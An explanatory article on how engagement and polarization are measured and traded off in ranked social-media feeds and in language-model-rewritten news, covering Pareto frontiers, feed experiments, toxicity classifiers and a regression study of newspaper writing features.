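# Trade-offs between engagement and polarization in ranked and generated content

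## Engagement, polarization and what a trade-off between them means

Social media companies use computer programs to decide which posts a person sees first, and publishers and advertisers increasingly use language models to write their content. Many of these companies tune their systems to hold attention. Some of what holds attention, such as outrage at political opponents, may also divide people. If it does, a company that tries to divide its audience less may lose clicks, time or revenue, and researchers have tried to measure how much. Their results are easy to misread because researchers use "engagement" for at least two things and "polarization" for several, and because "trade-off" has a more exact meaning than it does in everyday use.

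### Ranked and generated content

A ranker, the program that orders a feed, works on posts that already exist. Meta describes Facebook's ranker in four steps. The system first gathers an inventory of recent posts from a person's friends, groups and followed pages, leaving out those flagged for breaking the rules. It then collects thousands of signals about the posts, their authors and the reader. More than 100 models use these signals to make predictions, such as how likely the reader is to comment on a post. Finally, the system combines the predictions into one relevance score for each post and sorts the posts by score. On Instagram, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a lightweight model first selects about 700 posts, and a later stage scores about 500.

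The platform X, formerly Twitter, publishes the form of its scoring rule (X, 2026). A neural network predicts how likely the reader is to take each of fifteen actions, including a like, a reply, a repost and a block. The ranker multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results, with negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. A holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a reply and 0.05% of a block scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.025 = 0.175. A political jibe with chances of 4%, 3% and 0.1% scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.29. The jibe ranks higher, although the reader is less likely to like it and twice as likely to block its author.

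A language model has no inventory. It takes an input x, such as a draft article, and assigns a probability to every possible output text y; Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, write this distribution as π(y|x). Tuning the model means shifting those probabilities towards texts that score well on some goal. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a commercial case. Its researchers trained a reward model, which scores texts, on pairs of ads of which one had performed better. They assumed that the probability of ad y₁ beating ad y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores. They then tuned the language model to maximise

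reward − β × (distance from the reference model) − α × (length).

The reference model is the language model before this tuning, and the distance term keeps the new model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. The length term counters a tendency to write longer and longer ads. The reward model picked the better of two unseen ads about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so its signal was weak. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) states the commercial goal more directly, as maximising the click-through rate of the generated ad minus that of the human-written ad for the same product.

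A ranker can promote or demote a divisive post, but it cannot soften the wording. A language model has many more options because it can reword a story while keeping the facts. The two kinds of system are also merging. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg described AI-made images and video as a third pool of content, alongside posts from friends and posts from creators, and called it "nearly infinite".

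Companies tune for engagement because they earn money from it. Meta reported $60.8 billion in revenue for that quarter, $59.4 billion of it from advertising on its apps, and its finance chief named engaging experiences and success in monetizing the engagement as two drivers of revenue. News publishers have a similar motive. Readers who find articles engaging stay longer, come back, see more advertisements and may subscribe, as Cheng and colleagues point out. Ranking for engagement also appears to increase it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, reports that several of them keep some users on a roughly chronological feed for comparison. Those users spend substantially less time on the platform and return less often.

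Not every company accepts the goal. In January, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced tests of advertisements in the chatbot and stated, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." By the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), those advertisements were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. The January sentence is a statement of policy, and selling advertisements beside its answers still gives the company some reason to want more use.

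### Two uses of "engagement"

Cunningham and colleagues use "engagement" to mean an action a user takes on an item: a click, a like, a comment, a repost, or time spent looking. They distinguish it from retention, which is whether the user keeps using the platform, and from answers to survey questions such as "is this item worth your time?" Those answers record stated preferences, which can contradict behaviour. A person may stop at every post about a politician they hate and still say in a survey that they want fewer such posts.

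Studies of generated text often have no readers to observe. Cheng and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to score news articles from 1 to 10 on how well they attract attention and keep readers interested, and checked a sample of the scores against human raters. A higher score after a rewrite means that the model rates the article as more engaging, which doesn't establish that anyone would click on it or finish it.

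### The meanings of polarization

People who argue about whether the American public is polarized often mean different things by the word. According to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of mathematical models of opinion, Lelkes (2016) distinguished four aspects of polarization in *Mass Polarization*. Ideological consistency is how closely a person's views on different issues line up. Ideological divergence is the distance between the camps' views, and perceived polarization is how far apart the public believes the parties are. Affective polarization concerns people's feelings towards their own side and the other.

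According to *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025), most scholars define affective polarization as the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and toward the other, though some look only at dislike of the other party. The choice of definition can change a study's findings. For example, a voter who rates their own party 80 and the other party 20, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), has a gap of 60. If their rating of their own party drops to 70, the gap shrinks to 50, so polarization falls under the first definition but stays the same under the second.

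Measuring polarization from people's opinions involves a similar choice, between how extreme the opinions are and how far apart they are. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (2024) models a recommender designed to raise clicks and lower polarization together. In its simplest form, the polarization term is the sum of everyone's squared opinions, with zero as the neutral point, so it measures extremity. A population split evenly between −1 and +1 gets the same score as one in which everyone is at +1 and nobody disagrees.

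All of these describe people, whereas slant and divisiveness describe texts. Slant is the direction and degree to which a text leans left or right, while polarizing content is text that raters or classifiers judge politically divisive. A mild editorial in favour of lower property taxes has a slant but may anger nobody. A report that gives equal space to two furious senators has little slant but may still strike a rater as divisive. Cheng and colleagues read a score of political divisiveness as a measure of slant, reasoning that articles in *The New York Times* run from neutral to left-leaning, so a higher score in effect means further left. That is defensible for one newspaper, but in a mixture of outlets a high score could belong to a text from either side.

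A result for one of these measures may not hold for another. *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025) discusses surveys from 53 countries that link high affective polarization to democratic backsliding but show no such link for ideological polarization. In the United States, scholars still dispute whether disagreement over policy causes hostility between the parties or the two are largely separate. *Mass Polarization across Time and Space* (Mehlhaff, 2025) therefore estimates ideological and affective polarization separately, for 92 countries over 49 years.

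Experiments on feeds have the same problem. Bocconi University describes a study in which some users of X switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one. After seven weeks, they were more engaged and their opinions on several issues had become more conservative, but they disliked the other party no more than before. Researchers who had asked only about feelings toward the other party would have found no political effect. It is even harder to infer people's attitudes from the texts they read. A less divisive article may leave its readers as hostile as before, and researchers can find out only by measuring the readers' hostility.

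### Weights and the Pareto frontier

An objective is a quantity that someone wants to increase or decrease. Cunningham and colleagues warn that "platforms maximize X" can refer to objectives at four levels: company goals such as daily users, team goals over six to twelve months, the metrics used to decide, after a week or two of testing, whether to launch a new feature, and the terms in the ranking formula. A company that aims for more daily users may still include a term for quality in its ranking formula.

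The difficulty starts when two objectives conflict. Suppose an editor has five versions of one story, each with an engagement score (higher is better) and a polarization score for how divisive the text is (lower is better). The scores are invented. The last three columns show w × engagement − (1 − w) × polarization for three values of the weight w.

| Version | Engagement | Polarization | w = 0.8 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.2 |
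|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | **5.80** | 1.00 | −3.80 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 5.40 | **1.50** | −2.40 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 4.00 | 1.00 | **−2.00** |
| D | 7 | 6 | 4.40 | 0.50 | −3.40 |
| E | 6.9 | 4.8 | 4.56 | 1.05 | −2.46 |

Version D is a mistake whatever the editor's values, because B is both more engaging and less divisive. No version beats A, B, C or E on both goals, so these four form the Pareto frontier, which *Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation* (2023) describes as the set of solutions where no objective can improve without making another worse. A search engine or feed must still use one solution from that set, and the choice among the four depends on what the editor cares about.

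The formula above is a weighted sum, also called linear scalarization, which combines the two objectives into one number, with w as the weight on engagement. An editor who cares mostly about engagement sets w to 0.8 and gets A. Equal weights give B, and a weight of 0.2 gives C. Cheng and colleagues set up the publisher's problem this way, with weights that add up to 1. The recommender in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* uses a single trade-off parameter to weight one objective against the other.

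A weight's effect depends on the scales of the scores it multiplies, so equal weights aren't necessarily neutral. If the editor had scored polarization out of 100, with B at 50 and C at 40, a weight of 0.5 would have led the editor to choose C.

The amount of engagement lost for each point of polarization removed also changes along the frontier. An editor who moves from A to B gives up one point of engagement and removes two points of polarization. Moving from B to C gives up two points of engagement and removes only one of polarization. The size of the trade-off therefore depends on where a system starts, and a small loss of engagement in the first step is a poor guide to the loss in the next.

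Version E shows a limit of the method. A is best when w is above two-thirds, B when it is between one-third and two-thirds, and C when it is below one-third, so E is never chosen. Yet nothing on the list beats E on both goals. Varying the weights misses E because it falls short of the straight line between B and C. An outlet that showed B to 45% of its readers and C to the rest would average 6.9 on engagement, the same as E, with polarization at 4.45 instead of 4.8. E is therefore a poor choice for an outlet that can mix versions. An outlet that must print a single version might reasonably want E, but would never find it by varying the weights alone. This limit matters in practice because Cheng and colleagues approximate the frontier for their language models by trying different weights.

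### True trade-off or slack

An editor who prints B faces a true trade-off, because the system is on the frontier and any gain on one goal means a loss on the other. An editor who prints D has slack, because switching to B improves both. Observers can easily mistake slack for a trade-off. If the editor replaces D with C, polarization falls by two points and engagement by one, so reducing polarization seems to require losing engagement, even though switching to B would have improved both.

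A correlation between engagement and polarization doesn't settle whether there is a trade-off between them, either. Across the five versions, the two tend to rise together, but D is still a waste. Cheng and colleagues found the same tendency in their newspaper articles, where the more engaging ones were on average more divisive. Yet they tuned a language model that raised engagement scores over the originals without significantly raising polarization scores, so the original wording left room for improvement, at least on those scores.

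Slack is much easier to prove than a true trade-off. One better option is enough to show that a system was below the frontier. To show that a system is on the frontier, a researcher would have to rule out every alternative, including posts nobody has written and rankers nobody has built. If B did not exist, D would be on the frontier, since none of A, C and E beats it on both goals. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) describes this problem in work on recommenders that balance relevance to users against fairness to the items they recommend. Some earlier studies showed that a new system beat the systems it was compared with but did not compute the frontier, so nobody knows how much room for improvement remained.

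We therefore need evidence on whether real feeds and real texts are in the position of B or of D, which may differ between platforms. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, reordered or changed the feeds of American users on three platforms at once for up to six months. Affective polarization fell slightly on average. Active time fell on Facebook and Reddit, as we would expect if there were a true trade-off, but rose on X.

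## How engagement and polarization are measured

In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, people spent more time on X and became slightly less polarized. A browser extension measured time by checking every minute whether a platform was the active page, and it also logged each new post that appeared on the screen. The researchers measured polarization by asking people how warmly they felt towards each party and how comfortable they were having friends from it. They might have reached a different conclusion from the same feeds if they had counted replies instead of minutes, or scored the posts for rudeness instead of surveying the readers.

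### Clicks, time and other behaviour

Clicks are easy to record but are a weak measure of engagement, because readers click before reading the text. A misleading headline can get as many clicks as a good article, and someone who reads a whole post in the feed may never click.

Active time includes silent reading, but researchers have to decide when a person is present. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, ran a ten-day experiment on the X feeds of 1,256 Americans and counted the minutes the feed was in the foreground of the browser, including any time the person was away from the screen. Stray and colleagues excluded some of this idle time by combining whether the page was open with when new posts arrived. Neither study's browser extension could record phone use, and time spent doesn't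 measure whether people enjoyed it.

Average time spent also depends heavily on a few people. Participants in the study by Piccardi and colleagues spent a mean of 43.8 minutes a day on the feed, but the median was 19.2. The researchers therefore compared the groups with a test based on participants' rankings, which a few very heavy users cannot dominate.

Counts of likes and shares leave out most of what people look at. In the control groups of the same study, participants liked between 4% and 5% of the posts that stayed on screen for at least a second and reshared less than 1%. Engagement also varies in meaning. A like usually signals approval, but a reply can be praise, a question or an insult, and people share posts to mock them as well as to endorse them.

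Researchers can report likes, comments and similar actions as a total or as a rate per post viewed, and the two can move in opposite directions. If a new feed takes a user from liking 10 of 200 posts a day to liking 8 of 100, the rate rises from 5% to 8% while the total falls. Stray and colleagues had planned to report the rate, but a software fault spoiled their count of viewed posts on Facebook, so they reported totals. Totals did not always move in the same direction as active time. On Reddit, one of their rankers cut active time by 0.22 minutes a day but raised the total number of these actions by 0.06 a day.

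Retention is closer to what a company wants in the long run, but it takes longer to measure. Piccardi and colleagues used the number of sessions per day as a substitute, counting a new session whenever an hour passed between two viewed posts. Their ten-day experiment was too short to show who stops using the platform. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking, and argue that their six-month experiment therefore probably captured the effect after users had adjusted.

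Ratings of how engaging a text is do not measure behaviour. Raters read the text because that is their task, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may stop or move on because of the headline, the picture, the person who posted it or the next item on the screen. A rating also gives a text one score for all readers, although one person may read it for ten minutes and another may stop after a line.

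### What users say they want

People's stated preferences often differ from their behaviour. According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* (2026), 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. Yet Cunningham and colleagues report that users on roughly chronological feeds spend less time on a platform.

One explanation is that algorithmic feeds exploit habits that users would rather not have. Another is that people answering a survey imagine a chronological feed containing only posts they like. A third possibility is that the heaviest users tend to prefer the algorithm. In YouGov's poll, 44% of them prefer it and 38% prefer the chronological feed. The poll counts each person once, but total time gives more weight to people who scroll longer, so someone who scrolls for four hours a day counts as much as twelve people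 who scroll for twenty minutes. Most of the time spent on a platform may therefore come from people who like the algorithm, even if most users do not. The poll cannot show whether heavy users scroll more because they like the algorithm or have come to like what they use most.

Researchers can also ask people about their experiences instead of their preferences. Stray and colleagues asked whether, in the past two weeks, people had learned something useful on each platform, felt a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. The answers became slightly worse on average across the platforms, even though time on X rose. Survey answers are scarcer than usage data. The experiment produced about 1.6 million daily records of use but only 2,297 answers to an in-feed question about whether reading the platform that day made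 people angry, sad or disgusted.

### Feelings towards the parties

The usual measure of affective polarization in the United States is the feeling thermometer in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Respondents rate a party from 0 to 100, where 50 means they feel neither warm nor cold towards it and higher ratings mean they feel favourable and warm (Good Authority, *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further*, 2025).

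The University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes* reports that people in these surveys gave their own party an average rating of 70.7 in 1978 and the other party 48.0, a gap of 22.7 points. In 2024 the ratings were 70.1 and 20.6, a gap of 49.5. The gap more than doubled, although people's ratings of their own party hardly changed.

With more than two parties, researchers must decide how much weight to give each rival. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2024) weights each rival party by its share of supporters. Suppose a voter rates their own party at 80, a rival with 30% of supporters at 40, and another with 10% at 20. The gaps are 40 and 60, and the larger rival has three times the weight, so the voter's weighted average gap is ¾ × 40 + ¼ × 60 = 45.

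Stray and colleagues combined the thermometer with a measure of social distance, meaning how willing people are to have personal contact with the other side. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how comfortable they were having friends from each party. Because the two scales differ, the researchers standardized every answer by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. For each measure, they then subtracted the other party's score from the score for the participant's own party, and averaged the two differences.

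The index made a small effect easier to detect. The thermometer gap fell by 1.48 points from an average of 40.4, with a standard error of 0.79, and the gap in comfort with friends fell by 0.065 points on the seven-point scale. Neither change alone reached the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance. The change in the index did, probably because averaging two imperfect questions cancels some of the noise in each. The drawback is that few people know how to interpret a fall of 0.027 standard deviations.

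Piccardi and colleagues asked only about the other party. Their main effect, a 2.11-point rise in warmth, therefore measures something different from a 1.48-point fall in the gap between warmth towards one's own party and the other, part of which came from people cooling towards their own side. The effect also depended on when people were asked. The researchers put a slider in the feed, with no starting position or visible number, so that earlier answers would not guide later ones. On this slider the effect was 3.24 points, about 50% larger than in the survey after the experiment.

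As Good Authority points out, a cold thermometer rating does not prove hatred, and people asked about "the Democratic Party" may think of politicians and activists more than of their neighbours. Stray and colleagues asked about each party's voters, who may get warmer ratings. Respondents also soften their answers when speaking to an interviewer. In 2024, the average rating of the other party was 26 in live interviews and roughly six to eight points lower among people who completed the survey by themselves. That difference is several times larger than the effect of redesigning a feed. It can distort comparisons between an experiment and a historical trend, but it does not bias a randomized experiment in which everyone takes the survey in the same way.

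### Turning points into years

Researchers often make such a comparison to show whether an effect is large. Stray and colleagues state that affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades. Dividing the effect by that rate gives

1.5 points ÷ 0.6 points per year = 2.5 years.

They describe their result as a reversal of about two and a half years of increase.

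The conversion into years is arithmetically correct but less precise than it looks. Boxell and colleagues fitted a straight line to 17 American surveys between 1978 and 2020 and estimated that polarization rose by 0.56 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.75. Across that interval, 1.5 points equal two to four years of change. Boxell and colleagues also warn that the line is only a convenient summary, since polarization did not rise steadily. The effect of the feeds is uncertain too, with a standard error that gives a 95% interval from about zero to three points, or zero to five years at a rate of 0.6 points a year.

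The rate used to convert points into years of historical change also varies between studies. Piccardi and colleagues equate 2.11 points with three years, or about 0.7 points per year. At 0.6 points per year, the same effect would equal three and a half years. Part of the historical rise may also reflect changes in the survey itself. The election study held no in-person interviews in 2020, the last year of the series used by Boxell and colleagues, and people give colder ratings when no interviewer is listening.

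A more serious problem is that "two and a half years" suggests lasting change. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined 77 attempts to reduce partisan animosity and found an average shift of 5.4 points, equivalent to nine years of polarization at 0.6 points a year, that decayed within two weeks. Stray and colleagues reply that a platform can run a new ranker indefinitely, so its effect need not fade as the effect of a single session does. That is plausible, but they surveyed people while the new rankers were still running, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect would remain after they stopped.

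The same 1.48 points are less than 4% of the average gap in the sample. This percentage better shows how much hostility remained, while converting the points into years is useful mainly for comparing an effect with the speed of a long-term trend.

### Rating texts with people and language models

Researchers can measure how divisive a text is by giving human raters a rubric (a definition and a scale) and averaging their scores. Raters are slow and expensive, and they disagree. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which people agreed only about 70% of the time on most labelling tasks. They used GPT-4o-mini, with its randomness set to zero, to score 13,508 newspaper articles for engagement and polarization, and collected human ratings for about 1,000 of them.

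The model's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.72 for polarization and 0.65 for engagement, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores and ratings share about 52% of their variation for polarization and 42% for engagement. Cheng and colleagues consider these correlations similar to the agreement among people, but the comparison is loose because an agreement rate of 70% is not equivalent to a correlation of 0.7. The scores are good enough to compare large groups of articles, but an editor who used them to choose between two versions of one story would often choose differently from human raters.

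Correlation also doesn't reflect how the raters use the scale. An article that is one point more engaging is on average 1.09 points more polarizing by the model's scores and 0.73 points more by the human ratings, so the model's slope is about 50% steeper. The model may exaggerate the link, for instance by basing both scores on the same vivid wording, or the human ratings may understate it, since random errors in the engagement ratings would flatten the slope.

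The original articles averaged 7.68 for engagement, with a standard deviation of 0.82, which left little room for higher scores. When the model that scored them rewrote them to be more engaging, it gave almost every new version a 9. Scores this uniform cannot show which rewrites are better. The model may also be grading its rewrites by the same idea of engagement it used to write them.

The polarization score may amount to leftward slant in this newspaper, so its meaning is less clear than the correlation suggests. Cheng and colleagues repeated the scoring with a prompt about extreme views and left-leaning bias, and the results were largely the same. Slant and divisiveness may coincide in the newspaper, or the model may not separate them. Scoring a calm editorial for a higher minimum wage would help show which explanation is right, because such an editorial should score high on slant and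 low on divisiveness.

Testing the model only on articles from one side of the political spectrum can't show whether it treats both sides alike. If it gave an angry conservative column an 8 and an equally angry liberal column a 6, a publisher who used the scores to reduce polarization would tone down conservatives more than liberals. A direct test is to swap the parties' names and positions in the same text and see whether the score changes. High agreement with human raters would not show that the model is even-handed if the raters leaned to one side.

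### Perspective's toxicity and bridging scores

For years, researchers could score millions of posts for free with Perspective API, a service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day and offers no help with moving to another tool.

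Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion". This definition is awkward for research on engagement because it assumes that toxicity drives people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there. They conclude that the same toxic post can drive some readers away and keep others reading. The people who labelled the training data also did not follow the definition strictly, since they could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone.

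The score reflects the model's confidence that a comment is toxic, on an artificial scale that assumes half of all comments are. A score of 0.8 does not mean that a comment is twice as harmful as one scored 0.4, or that 80% of people would object to it. The classifier processes only the first 501 characters, roughly eighty words, so it would score a news article on its opening alone. It also has no information about who is speaking to whom, so it gives an insult between friends the same score as an insult to a stranger.

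Toxicity is also a poor substitute for related concepts such as incivility. Hartmann and colleagues report a test of Perspective on tweets by members of Congress that human coders had marked as civil or uncivil. Perspective's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged tweets that were uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that were flagged, did not exceed 0.33 out of 1 at any threshold. Politicians can be divisive in polite language, and a classifier built to find rudeness will miss much of that divisiveness.

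Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a standard collection of text prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. A study that compared feeds across those versions could have reported a drop in toxicity that came only from the change in the classifier. Nobody will be able to rerun the old scoring after the shutdown, though Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million pieces of text.

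Jigsaw later added experimental scores for "bridging" attributes, traits that may help ease division. Stray and colleagues used these alongside negative attributes. The table gives each classifier's AUC, the chance that it scores a random comment with the trait higher than a random comment without it; guessing would give 0.50.

| Bridging attribute | AUC | Negative attribute | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
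| Affinity: shared interests or outlook | 0.86 | Alienation: "us against them" | 0.93 |
| Compassion: concern for others' feelings | 0.91 | Fearmongering: deliberate alarm | 0.93 |
| Curiosity: questions meant to understand | 0.87 | Stereotyping: claims about a whole group | 0.88 |
| Nuance: several points of view | 0.88 | Moral outrage: anger at wrongdoing | 0.93 |
| Personal story: experience as support | 0.95 | Scapegoating: blame for others' faults | 0.91 |
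| Reasoning: specific, respectful argument | 0.87 | Identity attack: hate for who someone is | 0.97 |
| Respect: appreciation of another person | 0.96 | Insult: abuse of a person or group | 0.97 |

Stray and colleagues dropped the nuance classifier because it responded mostly to the length of a comment, even though its AUC of 0.88 was higher than that of three other bridging attributes. Long comments in the test data presumably contained more points of view, so a classifier that had learned to recognise length could still score well. They also dropped the profanity classifier because it flagged too many constructive comments.

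Language models are a possible replacement, but researchers have validated this approach less so far. For another ranker in the same experiment, GPT-4o-mini estimated on a scale from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find a post. The lower estimate became the post's bridging score, so a high estimate for one party could not offset a low one for the other. The team did not systematically validate this scoring method. Because the score also counts engagement as part of bridging, it is unsuitable for testing whether bridging posts are more engaging.

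### Antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity

Piccardi and colleagues wanted a measure of content that threatens democracy, whether or not it is rude. They took eight factors from a large experiment on people's attitudes, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2024), and looked for posts that express those factors.

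| Factor | What the post expresses |
|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike of the other party's supporters |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Willingness to give up democratic principles for party advantage |
| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violence against the other side |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Willingness to overlook democratic practice to elect one's own candidates |
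| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | Resistance to working with the other party |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general |
| Social distance | Resistance to personal contact with the other side |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Doubt about facts that favour the other side's worldview |

A small classifier first identifies political posts. GPT-3.5 then labels each of eight factors yes or no, and the number of yes labels is the post's score. A post scoring at least four counts as antidemocratic or hostile. Before the researchers changed any feeds, such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw. In earlier work, the model's labels had correlated well with human judgement.

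Because the measure counts the factors equally, in practice it probably captures hostility between the parties better than contempt for democracy. Partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts tend to occur together, so a post that sneers at the other party can reach the threshold on those four alone. Support for undemocratic practices, for violence and for undemocratic candidates makes up another cluster, but it has only three factors, so a post that endorsed all three and nothing else on the list would score 3 and not be labeled.

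GPT-3.5 labelled 34% of political posts in Republicans' feeds as hostile, compared with 29% in Democrats' feeds. Republicans may have seen more hostile posts, or the model may have judged conservative posts more harshly. The percentages alone don't show which explanation is right, and a platform that demoted posts by this score would need to know.

### From a text to its readers

Even a perfect measure of how divisive a text is would not measure polarization in its readers. A reader who already rates the other party at 0 on a feeling thermometer cannot rate it any lower after reading a divisive article. Another may dismiss an attack because they distrust its author. Raters may judge a report on corruption in a reader's own party to be highly divisive, but the report may narrow the gap between that reader's ratings of the two parties by making them rate their own party lower. Mild, factual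 news can widen the gap if it keeps confirming what a partisan already believes.

Researchers have to test the link by changing what people see and then asking how they feel. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues supports the eight-factor score, because people who saw fewer flagged posts grew warmer towards the other party and people who saw more grew colder. Support for the bridging attributes is weaker. When Stray and colleagues ranked posts by those attributes alone, posts moved on average by about 30% of the list's length, but they found no statistically clear change in the polarization index.

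## Studies of existing text: which features go with engagement and which with polarization

If the words that hold readers also divide them, an editor can't make an article less divisive without making it less engaging. The editor can avoid this trade-off if engagement depends mainly on some features of the text and polarization on others. Researchers have looked for such differences in existing newspaper articles, posts, videos and headlines.

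### Engaging and divisive articles in one newspaper

The 13,508 articles that Cheng and colleagues scored appeared in *The New York Times* between January 2019 and May 2021. One of the researchers had helped to collect them for an earlier study of what people share by email and on Facebook. The slope of 1.09 between their two GPT-4o-mini scores comes from this line:

polarization = −2.85 + 1.09 × engagement.

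An article rated 7 for engagement therefore has a predicted polarization of 4.8, and one rated 8 has 5.9.

The subject of an article could account for this. A report on a contested election may both engage and divide readers, while a piece about horse racing may do neither. Cheng and colleagues used a topic model, a program that estimates from an article's words how much of it concerns each of many subjects, and compared articles with similar mixtures of topics. The slope fell only from 1.09 to 1.07, and the slope in the human ratings also barely changed. They conclude that choices of language, such as tone and emphasis, affect both scores. That is likely, but the topics are too broad to rule out differences in subject. A report on an impeachment vote and one on a routine appointment both count as politics, and they would differ in engagement and divisiveness even if they were written in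 the same style.

Engagement accounts for only 14% of the variation in polarization, so the collection contains many engaging articles that are not divisive. The slope of about 1 therefore does not mean that the two goals trade off one for one. The slope also depends on which score predicts the other, because polarization scores vary much more than engagement scores (standard deviations of 2.37 and 0.82). The two slopes multiply to the share of variation explained, so the slope for predicting engagement from polarization is 0.143 ÷ 1.09, or about 0.13. An editor who chose articles one point less divisive would lose about an eighth of a point of engagement on average. The correlation is 0.38 in both directions.

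### Twelve features of news writing

To find out what explains the two scores, Cheng and colleagues took twelve features from earlier research on persuasion and news: three about structure, six about emotion and persuasion, and three about information. Earlier findings on some features conflicted. For example, one study they cite found that question headlines made readers less willing to engage, while another found that such headlines attracted more readers.

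The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to rate each feature from 1 to 10 in articles they had held back from training their own models. They then ran separate regressions for engagement and polarization on 1,118 of the original articles. Each number in the table is the difference in engagement or polarization associated with one more point on a feature, among articles that score the same on the other eleven. Numbers in bold differ from zero at the 5% significance level.

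| Feature | What a high rating means | Engagement | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Structure* | | | |
| Strong opening | The first lines catch attention | **0.27** | **−0.26** |
| Narrative structure | The article tells a story | **0.11** | **−0.13** |
| Framing as questions | The writer poses issues as questions | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| *Emotion and persuasion* | | | |
| Emotion level | The content is emotional | 0.05 | **−0.21** |
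| Dramatic metaphors | Vivid figures of speech | 0.00 | **−0.13** |
| Provocative language | Wording meant to set off a strong reaction | 0.02 | **0.72** |
| Definitive language | Assertive, certain wording | −0.01 | **0.17** |
| Call to action | The text urges readers to do something | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Urgency | The writer presents issues as pressing | 0.02 | **0.29** |
| *Information* | | | |
| Fact level | Specific facts that readers can check | 0.00 | **−0.25** |
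| Relevant statistics | Numbers that support the story | 0.00 | **−0.13** |
| Balanced framing | Several sides, fairly presented | 0.05 | **−0.36** |

Of the twelve features, only a strong opening and narrative structure are clearly linked with engagement. Ten are clearly linked with polarization, most strongly provocative language. Together the features account for about 61% of the variation in polarization but only 16% of the variation in engagement. Most of the variation in engagement, at least as scored by the model, therefore comes from something else, which may be the event itself, the people in the story or how much the reader already knows.

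Coefficients alone do not show how much a feature matters across a set of articles, since a feature with a large coefficient matters little if every article scores about the same on it. Cheng and colleagues therefore also calculated SHAP values, which divide a model's prediction for one article among the features. The method adds the features to the prediction one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes it. For a linear regression whose features are independent of each other, the result is simple:

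contribution = coefficient × (the article's score − the average score).

In an example with invented ratings, an article scores 7 for provocative language, where the average is 4, and 4 for balanced framing, where the average is 6. Provocative language adds 0.72 × 3 = 2.16 points to the article's predicted polarization, and balanced framing adds −0.36 × (−2) = 0.72 points. A feature's importance is its average absolute contribution over all articles. Narrative structure and a strong opening ranked highest for engagement, and provocative language and balanced framing ranked highest for polarization.

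### How much room the difference leaves

Simple correlations show the same pattern. Provocative language has a correlation of 0.68 with polarization and 0.24 with engagement. For balanced framing, the correlations are −0.58 and −0.11. A writer who tones down the language or adds another side might therefore lower polarization a good deal and lose little engagement. Improving the opening as well might even raise engagement. Cheng and colleagues say this is why a tuned model can serve both goals.

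How much engagement a writer can keep while reducing polarization depends on whether the writer can change one feature at a time. An article one standard deviation less provocative than average is typically 0.68 standard deviations less polarizing and 0.24 less engaging, a loss of 0.35 standard deviations of engagement for each standard deviation of polarization removed. Judging from the correlation in the whole collection, choosing less polarizing articles without regard to their wording would lose about 0.38. The comparison is rough because different models produced the scores, but it suggests that choosing less provocative articles keeps almost no extra engagement. Choosing more balanced articles loses less, about 0.19.

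In the regression, with the other features held constant, two points less provocation go with 1.44 points less polarization and only 0.03 points less engagement. This is a much better trade-off than in the earlier calculation. The two differ because less provocative articles also tend to have weaker openings and less of a story, and the regression links those features to engagement. There is therefore room to reduce polarization with little loss of engagement if a writer can remove the provocation and keep the strong opening, but much less room if the opening is strong because it is provocative.

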